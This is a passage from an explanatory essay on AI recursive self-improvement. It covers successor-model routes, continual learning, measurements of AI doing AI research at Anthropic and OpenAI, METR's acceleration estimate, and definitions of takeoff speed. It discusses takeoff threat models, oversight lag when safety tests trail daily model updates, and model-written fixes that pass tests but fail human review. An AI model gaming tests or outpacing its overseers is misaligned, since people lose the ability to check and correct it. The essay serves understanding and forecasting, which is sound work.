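The successor could be the same system with updated weights, a newly trained model, or a model that pools what many copies have learned. The difficulties are different for each.

A system that updates its own weights has the easiest handover and potentially the shortest rounds. But it remains the same network, with the same size and layout, and any damage from one update carries over to the next. After enough rounds, forgetting could cancel out the gains.

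Alternatively, the system could design and train a new model. It could then change anything, including how the network learns, which gives it far more room for improvement, but this would require another full training run. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) described attempts to have AI improve its own architecture and code as still in their infancy, though with promising early signs.

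The remaining route uses many deployed copies. Patel describes it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) and credits the idea to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents learn different jobs, then send what they learn to a central "hive mind" model, which trains on all of it in batches. If one agent learns tax accounting and another learns to run a warehouse, the next version of the model can do both. Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Patel suggested that it might happen "even if there's no more algorithmic progress", a prediction Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.

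People can't pool experience like this. For example, a surgeon can't copy thirty years of practice into a student. Training centrally on the pooled experience also avoids having to merge separately updated models, whose weight changes could interfere with one another.

Patel himself expects diminishing returns. The first thousand agents working as consultants would learn a lot, and the next thousand less. Suppose a lesson comes up in one consulting job out of a thousand. If a thousand agents do one job each, the chance that at least one of them encounters it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten thousand agents it is nearly certain, and a million agents would encounter it about a thousand times. After that, extra copies mainly help with very rare lessons.

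A more basic problem with pooling as a form of self-improvement is that learning tax accounting and warehouse management makes a model more useful but not better at building AI. If none of the pooled jobs is AI research, and nothing the copies learn improves how they learn, the model can become very knowledgeable without getting better at improving itself. The extra revenue from a more useful model could pay for more chips and researchers, but that is a much less direct loop.

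*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts a different order of stages. AI would first match people at AI research, then improve very rapidly at that research inside a data centre, and only later become expert in thousands of other fields by working in them. Pooling what AI systems learn across the economy would then spread the benefits of an intelligence explosion that had already happened, whereas Patel expects pooling to be the main source of improvement once AI reaches human level.

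*From AGI to ASI* (2026) divides the possibilities by whether the improvement is in the system's code and design, its data, or the way many agents divide up their work. A company could use all three at once.

### Agent-2, a system that never finishes training

*AI 2027* describes such a combination in a fictional scenario about an invented company, OpenBrain. It says the part set in 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times faster or slower.

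OpenBrain doesn't really finish training its model Agent-1, because it keeps releasing updated versions. In January 2027 it goes further with Agent-2, training the model almost continuously on video games, coding challenges and research tasks, and updating the weights every day. Each day's version learns from data that the previous day's version produced. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but it is only about as good as a 25th-percentile scientist at OpenBrain at deciding what to study.

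By March, copies of Agent-2 fill three huge data centres and produce training data day and night, while two more data centres update the weights. Thousands of other copies do research. They help find a form of memory that doesn't rely on written text, and a more efficient way to learn from the results of long, compute-heavy reasoning. OpenBrain builds both into a new system, Agent-3, and runs 200,000 copies of it.

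In this scenario, the daily updates make Agent-2 more capable, while the research changes how its successor learns. Agent-2's learning is also less like an employee's than the phrase "never finishes learning" suggests, because most of it comes from exercises inside the company. Much of the scenario's progress therefore doesn't require an agent that can pick up a skill from a few weeks at work.

### One turn of the loop

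A less dramatic example shows what one system would have to pass on to the next. Suppose the agent that repairs training runs notices that several runs failed soon after the same change in the mix of training text. It works out a more gradual change, tries it on a dozen small models, and finds that ten train better. It then turns its repair logs into exercises in diagnosing a failed run from its loss curve. The answer to each exercise is known because the repair worked.

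The company approves a full training run. A new network starts from random weights and trains with the improved schedule and the new exercises, while the old agent monitors the run. During post-training, the old agent demonstrates how it tracks down faults. The company then gives both agents the same small model and a week to improve it. If the new agent produces the better model, it takes over the job and the files, and the process repeats.

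| What the old system has | How the new system gets it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and documentation | The company copies the files | The old system never wrote some lessons down |
| Code, tools and tests | The company copies them | The new system inherits their faults |
| Records of past work | They become training data | Training picks up the wrong lesson |
| Skills in the weights | The new network imitates the old one | The demonstrations leave some skills out |
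| Discoveries about training | They shape the new system's design | A discovery fails in a larger model |

Only the skills stored in the old system's weights could depend on whether it changed those weights while working, and even those skills may have come from its original training.

### Whether the loop needs continual learning

A company could therefore run the loop with models whose weights are frozen between releases. The current model writes code, runs experiments and prepares data, and the next model learns from the results. *Prosaic Continual Learning* compares this to human evolution. Adults acquire knowledge, but their ability to reason about new problems doesn't grow, and large changes in human intelligence have come only over generations. AI generations are far shorter, so waiting for the next one delays improvement much less.

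Patel defends the opposite view by arguing that most jobs consist of small tasks that call for judgement and local knowledge and change from day to day, so nobody can build a training exercise for each of them in advance. He also points out that AI companies pay for special training in browsers and spreadsheets, which would make little sense if they expected their models to learn such things on the job soon. He acknowledges the reply that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately.

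If Patel is right, frozen models might do most AI research but leave some of it to people. Models would still help build better models, at a speed that depended partly on those people. So continual learning might be necessary for fully automating AI research, even though it isn't necessary for recursive improvement.

A reader defending *AI 2027* in the comments on Patel's post argued that even if each agent learns poorly, the whole collection of agents can learn. The collection would identify a task its agents do badly, build training exercises for it, train on them and update every agent. If it needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but has 20,000 copies each gathering experience at a person's pace, it still learns the job 20 times sooner than a person would.

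As an exception, the reader said that a collection of agents couldn't learn to win wars this way, because it can't send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Some AI research has the same problem. A company can run thousands of small experiments in parallel, but a full-size training run may take months and a large share of the company's chips. Anything that can be learned only from full-size runs has to be learned from a few examples, so an agent that learned as efficiently as a person would have an advantage there.

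### Whether continual learning would be enough

People learn continually, but most never improve a neural network. Even AI researchers, who learn throughout their careers, can't redesign how their own brains learn. An AI system could be in much the same position. For example, it might learn to repair training runs perfectly and then have nothing more to learn from that task.

To build a better learner, the agent would have to study its own learning. It might work out why it needed forty examples of a failing chip when an engineer needs three, and then find a change to the network or the training that would let its successor learn from ten. This is a research problem, and an agent that is good at repairs may not be good at research. According to 虎嗅网, most agents tested on *AI4AI-Bench* didn't modify the core learning algorithm when they had the chance to improve an AI system.

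Patel also doubts that companies will automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve continual learning, as some people expect. He finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century.

But an inventor doesn't need the ability that the invention provides, since people who couldn't fly built aeroplanes. The reader who defended *AI 2027* replied more specifically that the automated researchers only have to speed up the normal process. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, and AI comes to do nearly all the coding and much of the analysis, the last 5 to 15 of those years might shrink to between 1 and 3. That assumes research becomes about five times as fast. In *AI 2027*, fully automated coding makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because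 other parts of the work limit it. So the reply is reasonable, but it depends on AI contributing more than code.

The two abilities could also develop together. Improving how agents learn from experience is part of AI research, so agents that get better at AI research should get better at this too. Agents that learn better from experience should in turn become better AI researchers. Neither ability has to be complete before it starts to help the other. A modest improvement in note-taking might help agents run better experiments on memory, and those might lead to a modest improvement in updating weights.

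### Stages on the way

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap that divides recursive self-improvement into five levels. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), the AI system takes over another decision at each level.

At Level 1, the system carries out improvements that people designed. The repair agent might retrain a model as engineers instruct. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weaknesses and chooses how to fix them. It might discover, for example, that it often confuses bad data with bad chips. At Level 3, it decides what to learn next, and might arrange to practise on more chip failures. At Level 4, it uses feedback from its work after release to make lasting changes to itself, which is roughly what continual learning means. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process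 itself, including how it searches for ideas and evaluates results, and its successors inherit the new process.

The roadmap thus treats learning on the job and improving the improver as separate achievements. Of the 491 existing papers it classifies, 75.4% are at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, are at Level 5. These figures show what the papers work on, but are little evidence of how well the methods work. Sustained gains over successive generations of models remain an open problem.

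Level 5 doesn't require people to give up control. According to The Rundown AI, the roadmap allows them to set the objectives, protect the tests, decide what resources the system gets and veto a release. The level also doesn't indicate how much of the work a system does. A small program that rewrites its own search method could count as Level 5 and contribute nothing to a leading company's next model, while a Level 1 system that ran thousands of human-designed experiments a day could speed up that model's development considerably.

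## How much of AI development AI systems already do

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and run a growing share of the experiments, while people still choose most of the problems. The detailed figures come mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have studied their own staff. Both companies sell these systems, so outside checks matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has done the most thorough one so far.

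### Code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared code the company runs. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. The 80% is probably an underestimate, because the company can't trace every line to its author and other software generated some of the remaining 20%.

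In the second quarter of 2026, engineers also merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2024, after little change from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality.

The tasks have also become harder. METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a human would need, before a model fails it more than half the time. For Claude models, this limit rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours two years later. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reached at least 16 hours, close to the longest time METR's tasks can measure.

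At Anthropic, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate copy of Claude judged which sessions were successes, so the 76% figure is less certain than the upward trend. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. By changing one setting at a time, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. Claude did almost exactly what the repair agent does, but without the lasting learning.

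Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would never have assigned an engineer to the job, so the fixes didn't save four years of anyone's time.

Anthropic's staff disagree about how good Claude's code is. Many thought it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026. Reading it all has become a bottleneck, so another copy of Claude now checks every proposed change. Anthropic also ran this check on old changes, and the check found about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

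### Experiments

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small neural network and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

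A company can't expect its real training runs to become 52 times faster, because the speedup depends on how wasteful the starting code is, and engineers have already tuned the code for their largest models. A person with more time could also beat the human figure. But the starting code and the rules were the same for both models, so the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that Claude became much better at this kind of work within a year.

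OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, all the agents in the company's research organisation together ran for fewer hours than the people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users were using more than $7,000. Fewer people were asking their colleagues for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping researchers with their experiments, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

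A day of agent running time isn't equivalent to a day of human work, because the total includes hours that agents spend on the wrong approach. The number of experiments per researcher is more informative, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. However, OpenAI also had much more computing power by then, and it doesn't separate the effect of that increase from the effect of the agents.

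OpenAI believes it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon can still save a researcher most of that time, but it can't yet work unattended for a month.

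Outside tests give similar results. Chan and colleagues conclude that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, whereas the best systems in 2023 could complete only tasks that take experts seconds. Part of their evidence is PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether agents can post-train a language model, which would be a substantial part of building a successor. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

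### Research judgement

Good judgement is harder to measure than how fast code runs, because there is seldom a correct answer to compare with. To test it, Anthropic used real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a step that led the work off course for a while. It showed various models the session up to that moment and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

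Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. Similarly, a club chess player could improve on many of the moves that cost a grandmaster a game, but would still lose a match to the grandmaster.

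Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision is either a detour or a strong step, and Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong steps, it would win half the time overall only if about 68% of a researcher's decisions were detours. Competent researchers presumably don't take detours that often.

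The second test also gives some evidence that the judge wasn't simply favoring Claude's wording, since a judge with that bias would have favored it on the strong steps too.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more interesting than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. The gain is about 17 wins, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Anthropic calls it an "early signal", which seems about right.

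There is a little evidence about AI's role in larger research decisions. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. That ability could save a company many failed experiments, though choosing between two ideas is easier than thinking of a good new one. At OpenAI, high-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produce. This fraction may understate their role in planning, because a plan for a month of research might fit on one page while the code for it fills hundreds. But OpenAI also reports that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

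### Whole projects

In April 2026, Anthropic published its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from beginning to end. The project studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a problem in AI safety because people may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than they are, and experiments with two models are a way to study it in advance.

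The project had a clear scale for success. At the bottom was the performance of the weak model on its own. At the top was the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. A good method would train the strong model using only the weak model's supervision and still get it close to the top. The score was the share of the gap that the method recovered:

(result − bottom) / (top − bottom).

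For example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the properly trained strong model gets 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23%. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%. In the example, recovering 23% would mean getting 64.6% of questions right, and recovering 97% would mean getting 79.4% right. The agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them with experiments they designed themselves, and sharing what they found. They ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour.

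The agents worked 800 hours in total, while two researchers work about 80 hours in a normal week. Given ten weeks, the researchers would probably have recovered more than 23%, so the experiment doesn't show that an hour of Claude's research is worth more than an hour of a person's. But a company may care more that it could get 800 hours of research for $18,000 without hiring anybody.

A more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic releases. Such a failure is more likely when many agents try many ideas against a single score, since some ideas will succeed only because of quirks in the small models.

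People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. This took little time compared with the 800 hours, but it removed much of the difficulty, because the agents always knew how much progress they had made and how much was still possible. A researcher deciding how to address forgetting in neural networks, for example, doesn't have that information.

A March 2026 *Nature* paper by Chris Lu and colleagues describes the AI Scientist, an automated pipeline that comes up with its own research ideas, runs the experiments and writes up the results. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept more preliminary work than the main conference, and Chan and colleagues call the result an early proof of concept. Still, it shows that no stage from idea to finished paper requires a person. Peer reviewers don't test whether the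 ideas are good enough to improve a leading company's next model, which is a much harder standard to meet.

Demonstrations like these could be rare successes, so it helps to know how much ordinary work AI systems do by themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index for this. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate copy of Claude rated the category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

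By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervised. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. Chan and colleagues put the share that Claude led at 1% in March, while IT之家 gives a figure of under 1% for February.

An increase from 1% to 26% in about half a year is very fast, but the index may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. If Claude already did most of the work on many tasks in March, but people checked it slightly too often for those tasks to count as led by AI, a modest improvement could have made them all count at once. The index also depends on Claude's ratings of its own work.

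AI systems have therefore done several parts of AI development on their own, in the limited sense that they went from a stated goal to a finished result without help. Anthropic has shown this for speeding up training code and for the experiments in the supervision project. Lu and colleagues have shown it for a small research paper, and AIDE²'s developers have shown it for eight days of improvements to a research agent. Nobody has publicly shown an AI system deciding what a leading company should work on, or taking a new frontier model from the first idea through the full training run. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers there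 described "signs of life", though, which suggested that such contributions might come soon.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Researchers also read, think, discuss results and wait for experiments. If coding takes half of their time and more code can't replace the other work, even instant coding would only double their speed.

In practice, people change how they work when coding becomes cheap. They might test five versions of an idea where they would once have tested the most promising one. The extra tests are worth something, but less than the first. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a small economic model of this effect to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers really were. It uses these quantities:

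- *M* is the increase in code output, which is 8.
- *g* is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding.
- β is the share of research time that went on coding before AI.
- σ measures how easily extra code can stand in for other research work.
- *U* is the overall speed-up of the researcher.

If researchers divide their time as well as possible, then

*U* = [β·*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1).

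When β is one half, the speed-up hardly depends on σ, whose value nobody knows. The speed-up is about 2.7 when σ is 0.5, 2.8 as σ approaches 1, and 2.9 when σ is 2. So eight times the code would make research a little under three times as fast. If only half of the code was worth writing, *M* is 4, and the speed-up for σ near 1 falls to 2. Kwa presents the assumptions as his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

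Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have been thinking of an earlier METR trial, in which developers believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

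That trial used tools from early 2025. METR has since found that newer ones do speed developers up, but it has become hard to measure by how much. Trials compare how long developers take on tasks with AI and without it. When METR (2026) ran another, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were leaving some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI presumably helps most with those tasks, so the measured speed-up is probably too low. Surveys err in the opposite direction, so the true speed-up is likely to lie between the two estimates.

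High benchmark scores can also be misleading. In SWE-bench, a well-known test, a model is given a real bug report, and any fix that passes the project's own tests counts as correct. In about two years, models went from solving a few per cent of the problems to solving nearly all that are solvable. But the people who maintain these projects also want code that others can understand and build on. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, which found that maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass. The problem was worse a year earlier, when METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real tasks and found that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review.

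### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR tried to measure progress directly, because extra code, experiments and benchmark passes are all uncertain guides to it. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They used an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one measure of a model's capability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

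METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. By that guess, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised it to about 1.7.

The estimate is fragile, since other reasonable analyses of the same scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. To explain the difference, METR suggests that it may have understated how fast Anthropic was improving before, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

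Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including Anthropic's newest internal models, which the public has never seen, makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks with clear answers, where current training methods improve performance most easily. A model could improve twice as fast on these tasks without getting better any faster at deciding what to study.

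METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping competitors. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on both, although METR took no payment for the work and was free to disclose the removals.

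There is some reason to prefer METR's account to Anthropic's public statements. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Although Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, "about 2" would have been a fairer summary.

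### How much faster the researchers would have to be

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If methods used to supply half of the progress, compute still supplies the other half, so methods have to supply one and a half times the original total, which is three times what they did before. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

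Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). With compute unchanged, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it, she estimates 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

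She means that each researcher does everything, including thinking, ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast, and cites a model from the AI Futures Project that implies they would need to work about 8 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the speed-up it observed, or about 40x if the observed figure was 4x. Redwood Research finds this estimate very hard to believe, and it also looks much too high on Cotra's reasoning.

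Kwa's estimate for the spring of 2026, a little under 3, is well below all of these. If it was right, AI alone had not doubled the pace of progress by then, and some of the acceleration that METR measured must have come from other causes or from the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic has had stronger models since, and its staff now informally report working about 12 times as fast with the internal ones. That would fit Cotra's calculation well, but such self-reports have tended to be too high.

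## What "gradual" and "sudden" mean

If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, they now make a year's progress in a little over six months. Some people would call that the start of a takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Others would call it ordinary progress at a higher speed. They may disagree only about words, because people use "takeoff speed" for at least four things:

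- how long the passage takes
- whether the rate of progress rises along the way
- whether progress breaks from its earlier trend
- whether one developer pulls far ahead of the rest

A takeoff can be short and still follow earlier trends, or long and include a large break from them. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, describes continuity as a measure of surprise, so progress is continuous if people could have predicted it from what came before. Mathematicians use the word differently. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that even a "discontinuous" takeoff can follow a mathematically continuous curve.

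A high rate of progress is also different from a rising one. Ord imagines AI moving a company along the path that human researchers would have taken, but ten times as fast. The company would make a decade of progress every year, which could be very dangerous, but the shape of its progress curve would not change.

The size of a developer's lead depends partly on the pace of progress. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead amounts to five years of ordinary progress. Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's blog, suggests that in a very fast takeoff, six months could become a lead of centuries in weapons technology. But speed doesn't guarantee a single winner. If three companies are a week apart, a tenfold pace puts the leader only ten weeks of ordinary progress ahead.

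Many people say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one, which makes the discussion harder to follow. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term* argues that a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner than a sudden one, because AI at each stage helps produce more AI at the next.

### Three definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by their duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. A three-week takeoff would fall between moderate and fast.

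Whether progress counts as gradual or sudden also depends on the start and end points chosen. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, now a researcher at Forethought, estimated how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them. Assuming that AI reaches 100% by 2100, he gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year. For going from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research, he gave about a 10% chance. The two estimates differ, even though they describe the same expected future, because he expects AI to automate its own research before the wider economy. Progress would therefore already be fast by the time AI could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy.

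In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an enormous economic change.

AI Impacts applied the same rule to history, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify. A fast takeoff by this test would be very unusual, though estimates of output in 4000 BC are rough.

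*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows with simple arithmetic how abrupt a "slow" takeoff could feel. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from producing about as much as people to producing three times as much. Four years before that year begins, AI produces only about 1% as much as people. If human output grows by 3% a year, total output grows by roughly 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in successive years, then by more than 100% in the next. The economy more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the economy would grow by only about a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast.

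However, the economy may be a poor guide to AI progress. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky predicted that growth would stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligent system abruptly ended the world. He argued that designing a vaccine in an hour rather than a day achieves little when regulators take most of the time. Even if his forecast is wrong, AI could become far better at research well before factories, hospitals and official statistics reflect it.

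Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. Because this definition is based on pace, it doesn't depend on economic effects, which lag behind, or on an agreed end point. Three years of progress in six months, or six times the normal pace, would meet it. Ord's tenfold speed-up would also meet it, even if the pace never rose again, but METR's figure of 1.9 times would not.

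But the definition requires a standard year of progress to compare against. A given speed-up looks nearly twice as large against the pace of early 2025 as it does against Anthropic's pace in late 2026. The definition also doesn't specify how long the fast period has to last. Six months of very rapid progress followed by a long stall could count as an intelligence explosion and still leave AI well short of superintelligence.

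### Some hard cases

Suppose an AI system's research ability doubles every three days for thirty days. It improves about a thousandfold, with no gaps in the curve. By Chan and colleagues' definition, this is an intelligence explosion if people would have needed years to make the same advances. By Christiano's test, whether it is gradual or sudden depends on how the economy grows before and afterwards.

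Whether this month broke from the earlier trend depends on how the doubling time fell to three days. An attentive forecaster could have seen the month coming if the doubling time had shortened steadily from a year to a month and then to a week, but would have had no warning if it fell from a year to three days over one weekend. In either case, a government that needs six months to pass a law would have been too late.

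The same progress can also look gradual to a company's employees and sudden to the public. Suppose a model improves by 10% a month inside the company, which releases a new version once a year. Employees see twelve small steps, while the public sees a single jump to a model about 3.1 times as capable (1.1¹²). Chan and colleagues note that companies use their new systems internally first, and that outsiders might not see even substantial automation of research. Ord adds that larger steps between releases give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

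The difference could be even larger for physical technology. Planned Obsolescence describes a scenario in which AI capability climbs rapidly but smoothly for several years inside the AI companies, while batteries, materials and spacecraft improve at about their usual rate. The resulting system then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months or less, so people outside the companies see almost all of the change at the end.

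The remaining case is a system with no versions to compare, such as Agent-2 in *AI 2027* with its daily updates. If each update made such a system 0.5% better at research, it would be about six times as good after a year, but nobody could point to the day a successor replaced it. Ord accepts that some improvement loops have no clear generations. The developer can still save copies on fixed dates and give the January and July copies the same research task. A break from the trend would then show up as a period in which the system improved much more than usual.

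Frequent updates make progress smoother, but not necessarily easier to supervise. If a system updates daily and a safety test takes two months, the version that passes will be about sixty updates out of date when the test ends.

### The same progress on different scales

Even people who agree on a start, a finish and a point of view can disagree about the shape of the curve, because the shape depends on what they measure. Ord illustrates this with chess. Players' strength is usually measured by Elo rating, and the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so the same progress measured in odds is roughly exponential.

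Suppose a program starts level with some opponent who never improves, and gains 100 points a year. Ignoring draws, its record is:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program improves steadily in Elo, exponentially in odds of winning, and more and more slowly in games won. All three descriptions are correct, so a claim that AI progress is "accelerating" or "levelling off" is incomplete without the scale used to measure it.

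Ord's more extreme example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Suppose a system's reliability rises by one percentage point a month, from 96% of tasks to 100%. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, and then to infinity in the last month, when the system goes from failing one task in a hundred to failing none. Ord compares this to an early mathematical description of a black hole, in which a quantity became infinite at the edge only because of the coordinates physicists had chosen.

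Whether progress looks gradual also depends on whether one measures the technology or its results. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added rather little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in playing strength. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his more general point that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know which measure to graph, even if it didn't look gradual at the time.

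The time between two milestones, and whether any system of intermediate strength existed between them, are better grounds for calling progress sudden than the steepness of a line on a graph. These facts are the same on every scale that ranks the systems in the same order. For example, if one system first beats a certain opponent in March and another first beats a stronger opponent in May, the gap is two months whether the graph shows Elo, odds or games won.

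### Task length as a measure

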